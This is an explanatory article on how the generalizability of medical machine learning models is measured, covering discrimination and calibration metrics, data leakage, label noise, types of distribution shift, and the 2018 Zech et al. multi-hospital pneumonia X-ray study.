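# How the generalizability of medical machine learning models is defined and measured across hospitals, populations and equipment

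## How is the performance of a medical prediction model measured?

A medical prediction model is a program that uses data about a patient to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease or suffer a later event, such as death or a relapse. Developers build many of these models by machine learning. They give a program thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its estimates fit those outcomes. The model generalizes if it performs as well when the hospital, patients or equipment differ from those that supplied the training data. Checking this requires comparing the model's performance across settings, so the result depends on how performance is measured.

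### What goes in and what comes out

Some models take in a few facts from a health record. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, work through one that estimates the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. It has eight predictors, among them age, sex, low blood pressure and any earlier heart attack. Each predictor raises or lowers a running total *L*, which starts at about −4.37, and a fixed formula turns the total into a probability:

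$$p = \frac{e^{L}}{1+e^{L}}$$

Low blood pressure adds 1.39 to *L*, which multiplies the odds of death by four. Anyone with the list of weights can work out a patient's risk by hand.

Image models have no such list. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of simple calculations. They shrank each chest X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels and fed it to a network with almost seven million adjustable numbers. Like the heart attack model, the network outputs a score between 0 and 1, which the user reads as a probability.

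### Splitting the data by patient

Developers usually divide their cases into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the tuning set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and use the test set only to measure the finished model. Many papers call the tuning set the "validation" set, which can be confusing because "external validation" means something different. Zech and colleagues put 70% of patients in training, 10% in tuning and 20% in testing at the two hospital systems whose data included patient identifiers.

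Data should be split into training and test sets by patient, but many studies get this wrong. Two scans of the same person look alike for reasons unrelated to disease, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can get the second one right by recognizing the person. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021) demonstrated this using brain scans with random labels, which gave the model nothing real to learn. Accuracy was 50%, as expected by chance, when the data were split by patient, and 95% when they were split by image slice.

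Images from the same patient still often end up in both the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) audits public brain tumor data derived from 3,064 MRI slices of only 233 patients. In one dataset built from those slices, the audit could trace 201 test images to their originals, and for 192 of them, the training set contained another slice from the same patient. In dentistry, the review *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* found that only four of sixteen publications confirmed splitting their data by patient.

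### Where the labels come from

A label is the recorded answer that developers use to train and test the model. For death within 30 days, hospital records show whether the patient died. Pneumonia on an X-ray is harder to label. The label usually comes from the report a radiologist wrote at the time. Reading a hundred thousand reports by hand would take too long, so developers use software to extract the labels.

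In the study by Zech and colleagues, X-rays from the three hospital systems were labeled for pneumonia in different ways. At Indiana University, curators read the radiologists' reports. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) used software with handwritten language rules. For Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the researchers labeled 405 reports themselves and trained a text classifier on them to label the rest. They counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two, so a "positive" X-ray did not mean quite the same thing across the three systems.

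Large language models have since made extraction more accurate. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) reports that older rule-based software got up to 10% of labels wrong, while its own language model reached 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy on reports of arm and hand X-rays. Averages like these can hide poor results for a single finding. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) compared the existing labels of a large chest CT dataset with labels that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 extracted from the same reports. The two sets agreed 96.4% of the time overall, but only 79.4% of the time on enlarged lymph nodes. Radiologists reviewed 99 of the lymph node disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91.

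These checks compare labels with the text of a report, which may itself be wrong about the image. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), three radiologists therefore compared each study's extracted labels with the X-ray itself. This is a better check, but experts also disagree about what an image shows. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which seven expert radiologists judged 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on 52.

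Label errors can make a good model appear to perform badly, especially when the disease is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a disease that affects 10% of patients and a labeler that finds every real case but also mislabels 10% of healthy people as sick. Among 1,000 patients, this labeler marks 190 as sick, of whom 100 are sick and 90 are healthy. A perfect model flags only the 100 sick patients, so it is scored as finding 100 of 190 labeled cases, or 53%.

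### Ten patients and a threshold

Suppose a model has scored ten invented patients for pneumonia, and the labels are correct.

| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Pneumonia | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 4 of 10, or 40%. To act on the scores, a doctor needs a threshold. Patients who score at or above it count as high risk. With a threshold of 0.5, patients A to E count as high risk, including three who have pneumonia and two who do not.

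- Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags: 3 of 4, or 75%. It misses F.
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves alone: 4 of 6, or 67%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are sick: 3 of 5, or 60%. Unlike the other two, it shifts with prevalence even when the model treats sick and healthy patients exactly as before.

A threshold of 0.3 would catch all four sick patients (sensitivity 100%), but specificity would drop to 50% and positive predictive value to 57%. The choice of threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, which is a medical judgment. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Doctors often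 use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Among 894 women, ADNEX at that threshold flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumors and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 95%, its specificity 64% and its positive predictive value 72%.

The AUC (area under the curve), also called the c-statistic, measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The ten patients form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one sick and one healthy person. The sick patient has the higher score in all but three pairs, because D scores below C, and F scores below both C and E. The AUC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect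 ranking would give 1.

### Calibration

The AUC's major weakness is that it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a second model gives the four sick patients in the same group of ten scores of 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06, and the six healthy ones 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02. Every sick patient scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But the scores add up to 0.5, which means the model predicts half a case of pneumonia in a group that has four. A doctor who treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 10% would treat nobody.

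This model lacks calibration, which is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will turn out to have the disease. Three numbers summarize calibration.

The first measure is the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E), where the expected number is the sum of all the predicted risks. The first model's risks sum to 5 and 4 events occurred, so its O:E is 4/5 = 0.8 and its risks are somewhat too high on average. The second model's risks sum to only 0.5, so its O:E is 4/0.5 = 8, meaning that eight times as many events occurred as it predicted.

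The other two come from refitting the predictions to what happened. Both use the logit, the logarithm of the odds: logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For the calibration intercept, the analyst looks for the single number α that, added to every patient's logit, brings the predictions into line with the observed total:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{true}}) = \alpha + \text{logit}(p_{\text{model}})$$

An intercept of 0 is ideal. A positive value means the model underestimates risk, and a negative value means it overestimates risk. In the table of ten patients, α is about −0.6.

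For the calibration slope, the analyst also lets the spread of the predictions change:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{true}}) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(p_{\text{model}})$$

The slope is *b*, and its ideal value is 1. (The *a* in this formula generally differs from the calibration intercept, because the analyst estimates it together with *b*.) A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, for instance, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a common cause is overfitting, in which the model fits random quirks of its training data. They cite a heart disease model, developed at 18 European and American centers, that had a slope of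 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 among patients in Innsbruck, Austria.

Judging a model takes more than one of these measures. The heart attack model that Riley and colleagues describe had an O:E of 1.01 in 38,642 patients, close to the ideal of 1, but a calibration slope of only 0.72. It was accurate for the many patients at low risk but overestimated risk for those with a predicted risk above about 20%. Statisticians therefore prefer to see the whole calibration curve, which plots observed frequency against predicted risk.

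Once the analyst has estimated *a* and *b*, the second formula can also convert each original prediction into a corrected one. ADNEX had underestimated risk, with an O:E of 1.23, an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93. Recalibration on the same 894 women changed these to 1, 0 and 1, a result guaranteed on the data used to fit the correction. The AUC stayed at 0.911 because the correction didn't change the patients' ranking by risk. At the 10% threshold, however, sensitivity rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%, because more women had corrected risks above the threshold.

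Miscalibration can affect patients' treatment in ways that the AUC does not measure. Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, had nearly equal AUCs (0.771 and 0.776) in a test on two million people, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% risk threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206.

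### What a confidence interval covers

Any test uses a limited number of patients, and a different sample of patients would have given a slightly different AUC. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many test sets from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the AUC for that population. Researchers can compute such an interval with the bootstrap, in which a computer draws patients from the test set at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the AUC, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For ADNEX, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.894 to 0.927.

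The width of an AUC's confidence interval depends heavily on the size of the smaller group, usually the patients with the disease. When Zech and colleagues tested their model, trained on NIH X-rays, on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, only 39 of which showed pneumonia, the AUC was 0.725 with an interval from 0.644 to 0.807. At Mount Sinai, where about a third of X-rays had a pneumonia label, the same model's interval was far narrower, from 0.683 to 0.706. An interval can also be too narrow if the calculation treats several images of one patient as if they came from different patients.

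A confidence interval calculated from one hospital's patients doesn't account for differences between hospitals. Testing ten times as many patients at that hospital gives a more precise estimate of the AUC there, but doesn't show what the AUC would be at another hospital. A model that predicts death from COVID-19 had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, but its prediction interval, the range in which the AUC for a new group is expected to fall, was 0.63 to 0.87.

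An internal test evaluates a model on unseen patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. The result predicts future performance only if future patients come from the same distribution as the test patients, meaning the same mix of people and diseases, imaged on the same machines and labeled by the same rules. A random split makes the training and test sets alike in these respects, but it does not ensure that patients who arrive next year or at another hospital will be similar.

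## What does it mean for a medical model to generalize?

Anyone who wants to check a claim that a model generalizes has to know which patients the claim covers, which measure of performance it refers to and how large a loss is acceptable. Write *f* for the model and *P* for the training distribution, the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the training data. *Q* is the target distribution: the patients, machines and labels that *f* will meet in use. *M* is a performance measure on which higher is better, such as the AUC, and *M<sub>Q</sub>*(*f*) is the value *f* would reach on an unlimited supply of patients from *Q*. Last comes a tolerance ε, the largest loss the user will accept. Then *f* generalizes from *P* to *Q* if

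$$M_P(f) - M_Q(f) \le \varepsilon$$

The left-hand side is the generalization gap. An internal test estimates its first term, and an external test, which uses patients from a hospital that contributed no data to training, estimates its second.

Published claims often leave out *Q*, *M* or ε. De Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023) complain in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* that even best-practice guidance includes the instruction to "describe the generalizability of the model" with no mention of the type of generalizability or whether it suits the intended use.

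### Naming the patients, the measure and the tolerance

*The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical hospital A whose model identifies patients at high risk of catching a contagious diarrheal infection on the ward. The model works well there but poorly at hospital B, a rural partner that adopts it, because only hospital A has a program for careful antibiotic use. The model doesn't generalize if *Q* is hospital B's patients, but as far as anyone can tell it does if *Q* is next year's patients at hospital A, so hospital A has no reason to stop using it.

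The choice of *Q* also changes how to interpret an external test. Suppose a model does badly on external patients who are unlike anyone in its training data. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* that this may matter little if the model will be used only at its development site, especially if software there can detect unusual patients. If the external hospital plans to use the model, those patients are part of the target population and its poor performance on them counts fully.

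Changing the performance measure can also reverse the conclusion about whether a model generalizes. The COVID-19 death model from the previous section had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients, which seems respectable, but Van Calster and colleagues also report its calibration in those groups. Only 65% of the predicted number of deaths occurred, and the calibration slope was 0.50, which means the predicted risks were far too extreme. In a new group of patients, the ratio of observed to expected deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89.

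The right measure of generalization depends on how doctors will use the model. FIB-6 is a liver disease score derived from patients with hepatitis C. Researchers later tested it on 2,472 patients with fatty liver disease in six countries. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, its negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who don't have advanced disease) was high, but its specificity was fairly low. Doctors could therefore use it to rule out advanced disease in patients with fatty liver disease, but not to confirm it.

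Researchers give tolerances the least thought. Van Calster and colleagues describe two common rules and find no scientific basis for either. One accepts a model if the confidence interval of its external AUC includes the originally reported AUC, and the other if the external AUC exceeds a fixed value such as 0.7 or 0.8. The first rule is easier to pass with a small test, which produces a wide interval. An interval like the one from Indiana in the previous section, 0.644 to 0.807, would count as confirming an original AUC of 0.80, even though the best estimate had dropped to 0.725. The second rule uses the same cutoff whatever the model is for. It would make more sense to start from the decision the model supports and ask how many missed cases or needless operations doctors and patients could accept.

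### A small loss, a good result, or a good result everywhere

The inequality above covers only one of three things that people mean by generalizing. A model can have a small gap and still be useless, as when its AUC goes from 0.62 to 0.61. A model whose AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.88 has a large gap but may still beat whatever the new hospital uses now.

A hospital that is deciding whether to adopt a model therefore cares more about absolute performance on its own patients:

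$$M_Q(f) \ge c$$

where *c* is the lowest acceptable value. A company that wants to sell the model to hundreds of hospitals, or a regulator that must approve it for all of them, needs a stronger claim, about a whole family 𝒬 of sites:

$$M_Q(f) \ge c \quad \text{for every } Q \text{ in } \mathcal{Q}$$

Requiring a model to perform well at every site is strict, and the requirement could be relaxed to 90% or 95% of sites. Either way, results from a single external hospital are very weak evidence for a claim about the family of sites.

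A model can generalize under one of the three readings and fail under another. The gastroenterology review describes a model that predicts death among hospital patients with cirrhosis, developed on 7,239 patients at 115 centers. Its overall AUC was 0.815. In 28,670 US veterans the AUC was 0.859, so the gap was negative and the model passes the first reading at any tolerance. With *c* set at 0.80, it also passes the second reading for veterans. But within the original cohort, the AUC was 0.867 in upper-middle-income countries and 0.768 in countries below that income level, so with the same *c* the model fails the third reading if the family includes hospitals in poorer countries. The veterans were 96% male, so their result doesn't show how well the model works for women.

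### Reproducibility and transportability

In 1999, Justice, Covinsky and Berlin divided generalizability into reproducibility and transportability in *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*. *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* quotes their definitions in full. Reproducibility is accuracy in patients who were not part of development but come from the same population, or a fresh sample from *P* in the notation above. Transportability is accuracy in patients from a different but plausibly related population, a *Q* that differs from *P*. The "plausibly related" condition keeps the requirement reasonable, since nobody needs a model for prostate biopsies to work outside that setting.

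An internal test can only measure reproducibility. Whether an external test measures transportability depends on how much its patients differ from those used to develop the model. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, treat the two as ends of a scale. They developed a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, on 1,295 patients in primary care and tested it on three other groups. The first group, 791 primary care patients, was barely distinguishable from the development patients in a statistical comparison, so good performance there was mostly evidence of reproducibility. The other two groups differed clearly, but the type of clinic was a poor guide to how much. One came from secondary care, and the other, from primary care, differed at least as much. In that primary care group, 46% had an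 abnormal result on a key blood test, against 69% in the development group.

Justice and colleagues listed five kinds of transportability, which Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, summarize. A model may have to cope with another period, another place, other methods of data collection, another range of disease severity, or another length of follow-up. De Hond and colleagues reduce these to three:

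- Temporal: the same hospital at a later date. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, shows why this is worth testing. In Britain and Ireland it predicted 5.6% mortality at the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011, when actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC showed no steady decline.
- Geographic: another hospital, region or country. The patients usually differ, and so does the way staff measure and record things, which tends to make this a harder test than waiting a year or two. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* makes the general point that a test is stronger the more its patients differ from the original ones.
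- Setting to setting, which de Hond and colleagues call domain validation: from hospital to nursing home, from emergency to surgical patients, or from adults to children.

Researchers still define these terms differently. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generalizability from transportability by whether the target population includes the one the model was developed on. For a model developed on patients hospitalized in Manchester, use in all UK hospitals is a matter of generalizability, because that population contains the Manchester patients. Use in primary care is a matter of transportability, because the two populations don't overlap. Justice and colleagues would have called both transportability, so it helps to check how a paper defines whichever term it uses.

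### Moving the model or rerunning the recipe

A hospital that reports successfully adopting another hospital's AI may have installed the finished model, or it may have followed the same training recipe on its own data. The recipe, *A*, consists of the choice of inputs, the type of model and the procedure for fitting it. It produces the model *A*(*D<sub>P</sub>*) from the first hospital's data, *D<sub>P</sub>*, and a model with different weights, *A*(*D<sub>Q</sub>*), from the second hospital's data, *D<sub>Q</sub>*. If *M<sub>Q</sub>* measures performance at the second hospital, the first hospital's model generalizes when *M<sub>Q</sub>*(*A*(*D<sub>P</sub>*)) is high, and the recipe generalizes when *M<sub>Q</sub>*(*A*(*D<sub>Q</sub>*)) is high. Futoma and colleagues suggest that the recipe may often generalize where the model does not, since the second hospital can learn from the first how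 to prepare data and then train, test and monitor its own system.

In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from the health records of emergency admissions at four English hospital groups, setting the thresholds for a sensitivity of 85%. At each group, they compared four options: models from the other groups unchanged, the same models with a locally chosen threshold, the same models after further training on local data, and a model trained on local data alone.

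At Portsmouth, the unchanged models had an average AUC of 0.869, further training raised this to 0.889, and the purely local model reached 0.902. The difference in sensitivity was larger. The unchanged models detected 67% of cases on average, well below the intended 85%, and a local threshold raised this to 79%. Changing the threshold left the AUC at 0.869, so the AUC alone would not have shown the low sensitivity or the improvement from the local threshold.

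Local training wasn't always best. At Bedfordshire, the local model's AUC was 0.902, slightly below the 0.915 of the imported models, but the difference could easily be chance because Bedfordshire had only 1,177 patients, against more than 10,000 at each of the others. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a more recent study of intensive care, found that simple models trained only on local data often beat complex models trained elsewhere. In both studies, training a model locally worked at least about as well as importing one. That is useful to a hospital with plenty of data and the staff to do the training, but it doesn't much help a small clinic that wants to buy a finished product.

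### What can differ between two sites

Distribution shift is any difference between *P* and *Q*. To locate the difference, one can split the joint distribution of inputs *X* and outcome *Y* into factors, in either of two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

*P*(*X*) is the distribution of inputs across patients, and *P*(*Y* | *X*) is the probability that a patient with given inputs has the disease. *P*(*Y*) is the prevalence of the disease, and *P*(*X* | *Y*) is the distribution of inputs among patients with or without it.

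Both splits are always mathematically valid, but *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) explains that which one is useful depends on what causes what. When a biopsy determines whether a mole is cancerous, the outcome causes the image, because cancer affects how the mole looks. When the label is a dermatologist's judgment by eye, such as "suspicious", the image causes the label. The test is whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. If so, the image is the cause. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist looked at the image but may also have known the patient's blood results.

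Castro and colleagues add the patient's actual anatomy, *Z*, of which the image is an imperfect measurement. This gives two causal diagrams, each with its own factors:

$$Z \to X \to Y: \quad P(Z)\,P(X \mid Z)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

$$Y \to Z \to X: \quad P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Z)$$

They then add a node, *D*, for the site (training or use), with an arrow to whichever variable behaves differently between the two. An arrow from *D* to *X*, for instance, means that the same anatomy produces different images at the two sites. In each type of shift, one factor changes while the others stay fixed.

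| Shift | What changes | Usual source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (population shift) | *P*(*Z*), and with it *P*(*X*) | Population | Mostly older patients in training, younger ones in use |
| Prevalence shift | *P*(*Y*) | Population, referral | Pneumonia common among inpatients, rare in a screening clinic |
| Manifestation shift | *P*(*Z* given *Y*) | Population | Different forms of sepsis dominate at two hospitals |
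| Concept or labeling shift | *P*(*Y* given *X*) | Hospital practice | One hospital counts "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia, another does not |
| Acquisition shift | *P*(*X* given *Z*) | Equipment | Research MRI at 3 tesla in training, ordinary 1.5 tesla scanners in use |

Researchers disagree most about covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) follows the usual definition, in which *P*(*X*) changes and *P*(*Y* | *X*) does not. Wan and colleagues drop the second condition because they think it rarely holds. One of them had compared the general population with patients referred to sleep clinics. Even after matching on every measured characteristic, prediction worked better in one group than in the other, because the data did not include everything that leads a doctor to refer a patient.

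*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* also counts new scanners as a source of covariate shift, which is correct only if *P*(*Y* | *X*) stays the same across scanners. If a certain shade of gray indicates fluid on one scanner and healthy tissue on another, the same *X* carries a different risk, and *P*(*Y* | *X*) has changed along with *P*(*X*). Castro and colleagues avoid this problem by treating acquisition shift as a separate category.

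### Which measures a change of patients disturbs

Covariate shift and prevalence shift tend to affect different measures of performance. Calibration concerns the outcome given the inputs, *P*(*Y* | *X*), so it can stay the same under covariate shift, when *P*(*X*) changes. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC concern the inputs given the outcome, *P*(*X* | *Y*), so they can stay the same under prevalence shift, when *P*(*Y*) changes. Van Amsterdam (2024) formalizes this observation as two theorems in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*.

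Under covariate shift, where only *P*(*X*) changes, a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated, provided that the new site has no kinds of patients who were missing from the old one. Its AUC can still change. For example, a hypothetical model predicts the risk of heart disease within ten years only from whether the patient has diabetes. It correctly gives a risk of 30% to patients with diabetes and 10% to those without. In a general practice where one patient in five has diabetes, its AUC is 0.63. In a diabetes clinic, it predicts a 30% risk for everyone, and 30% of them do develop heart disease, so it is still perfectly calibrated. But it can no longer rank any patient above another, so its AUC falls to 0.5, even though neither the model nor the disease has changed.

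The theorem does not cover kinds of patients who are missing from the training data, so it does not guarantee that a model trained only on data from adults will work for children.

### The same model at two prevalences

For prevalence shift, take a pneumonia model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and use it at two sites where 34.2% and 1.2% of X-rays show pneumonia. (These are the shares of positive labels at Mount Sinai and the NIH in the study by Zech and colleagues.) If π is the prevalence, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

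$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.20\,(1-\pi)}$$

In numbers of X-rays:

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Prevalence 34.2% | Prevalence 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 342 | 12 |
| With pneumonia and flagged | 308 | 11 |
| Without pneumonia | 658 | 988 |
| Without pneumonia but flagged | 132 | 198 |
| Positive predictive value | 308/440, about 70% | 11/209, about 5% |

At the first site, a doctor who gets an alert will usually find pneumonia. At the second, 19 alerts in 20 are false, and staff may well start to ignore them.

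By van Amsterdam's other theorem, a model has the same AUC, sensitivity and specificity at both sites if sick patients have the same distribution of features at both, and healthy patients do too. Changing the proportion of sick patients does not change how their scores compare with those of healthy patients.

Calibration fails badly. The odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the image are 0.342/0.658 = 0.52 at the first site and 0.012/0.988 = 0.012 at the second, about 43 times lower. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds fall by the same factor. If the model was well calibrated at the first site, a patient at the second with a predicted risk of 50% has an actual risk of about 2%. The calibration slope is still 1, but the intercept is ln(1/43), or about −3.8. Adding −3.8 to every logit would correct the predictions, but that requires knowing the new prevalence, and Wan and colleagues caution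 that an accurate figure is hard to get in everyday practice.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured these effects in 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task, then drew test sets in which the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. Calibration error grew with the imbalance. Without recalibration, accuracy differed between the original and new test sets by as much as 0.18, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, by as much as 0.46. The AUC held steady. The team changed only how many images of each class they drew, so the sick patients looked alike across test sets by design. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real hospitals meet that condition. Godau and colleagues also found that only one of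 53 papers using the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration, which suggests that few developers worry about the problem.

Evidence from real hospitals is mixed. Van Amsterdam reasoned that diagnosis usually means inferring a cause from its effects, so a change in patients should mostly alter *P*(*Y*), the frequency of the outcome, and have little effect on the AUC. Prognosis usually means predicting an effect from its causes, so the AUC should change more. In 1,170 external tests of cardiovascular models, the change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of those tests involved diagnostic models, and the data didn't cover calibration.

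One clear exception is a deep vein thrombosis model, cited by Wan and colleagues, that had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care than in secondary care, where it was developed. They classify this as prevalence shift, but a change in prevalence alone can't lower sensitivity or specificity. The patients with clots, or those without, must also have differed between the two settings, perhaps because doctors refer the more obvious cases. Systematic reviews have often found that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, a pattern called the spectrum effect.

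### When labels, practices or machines change

Concept shift almost always disturbs calibration, because it changes the risk associated with given inputs. It may or may not change the AUC. If an antibiotic policy halved every patient's risk of infection, a model trained at a hospital without the policy would predict twice as many infections as occurred but still rank patients in roughly the right order. If the policy mainly protected the patients previously at highest risk, the ranking would get worse too. When only the labels differ, a model can look miscalibrated without being any worse at recognizing disease. For example, a model trained where "possible pneumonia" counts as positive will seem to overestimate risk at a hospital with a stricter labeling rule.

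Manifestation shift changes how disease appears in patients, so it can change sensitivity and the AUC even when prevalence stays constant. Acquisition shift can change any of the measures, depending on whether the new machine raises or lowers all the model's scores together or changes their order.

Acquisition shift can also come from questionnaires and doctors' judgments, which are measuring instruments just as scanners are. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumors, whom 40 clinicians examined at 19 hospitals. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, because some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*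 found that such differences can substantially change how well a model predicts. A model trained on careless blood pressure readings has adjusted to their errors, so it may do worse at a new hospital that measures carefully.

Moving a model between hospitals usually involves more than one of these shifts. In the MRI example from Castro and colleagues, the research patients were mostly older and were scanned on a stronger machine, so moving to ordinary clinical use changes brain size and the frequency of tumor types as well as image quality. Van Amsterdam argues, counterintuitively, that if a model's AUC and calibration are both unchanged at a new hospital, the most likely explanation is that the two hospitals have similar patients, which makes the test an easy one. There is better evidence that a diagnostic model will work elsewhere if its AUC holds while its calibration changes with the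 prevalence.

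## What did the 2018 study of pneumonia detection across three hospital systems find?

When Zech and colleagues published their pneumonia study in November 2018, they knew of no earlier work that had tested a radiology network on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. They rebuilt CheXNet, a pneumonia detector that another team had trained and tested on X-rays from the NIH, and trained versions of it on data from different hospitals. They then tested every version on X-rays from all three hospital systems.

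### The hospitals and the models

After removing side views, the team had 158,323 frontal chest X-rays.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays with a pneumonia label | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

Pneumonia labels were about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, partly because the patients differed and partly because Mount Sinai's looser labeling rule also counted possible cases. Among Mount Sinai X-rays with a recorded machine type, 80% came from portable scanners, which technicians wheel to the bedside of people too ill to travel to the radiology department. All of Indiana's X-rays came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues thought either the patients or the labeling rule could produce a large difference, but they had too little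 information about the patients to separate the two effects.

The team used a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block. The network had already been trained on everyday photographs, and the team trained it further on X-rays to make three models: one from NIH data, one from Mount Sinai data and one from both, called the joint model. They trained each model to detect nine findings because they expected the extra ones to improve training, but they evaluated only pneumonia detection. None of the models was trained on Indiana's X-rays, so Indiana was an external site for all three.

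### Three of five comparisons

The table gives each model's AUC on each test set, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Trained on | NIH test (22,062 X-rays) | Mount Sinai test (8,388) | Both pooled (30,450) | Indiana (3,807) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.773 (0.766–0.780) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | 0.862 (0.856–0.868) | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
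| Both | 0.733 (0.703–0.762) | 0.805 (0.796–0.814) | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

The study's best-known result is that internal performance was significantly better than external performance in 3 out of 5 comparisons. The NIH and Mount Sinai models were each tested at two external sites, and the joint model at one. The NIH model lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model lost 0.085 at the NIH, and the joint model lost 0.116 at Indiana. Chance alone would rarely produce drops that large. The NIH and Mount Sinai models lost 0.025 and 0.046 at Indiana, which could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.58 and 0.27).

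The study's abstract describes performance in those last two comparisons as "equivalent", but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are too imprecise to show that. The 95% confidence interval for the loss in AUC at Indiana, calculated from the published intervals, runs from about −0.06 to 0.11 for the NIH model and from about −0.04 to 0.13 for the Mount Sinai model. Either model could have lost more at Indiana than it did at the hospital where its loss was significant. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of cases may have hidden some drops.

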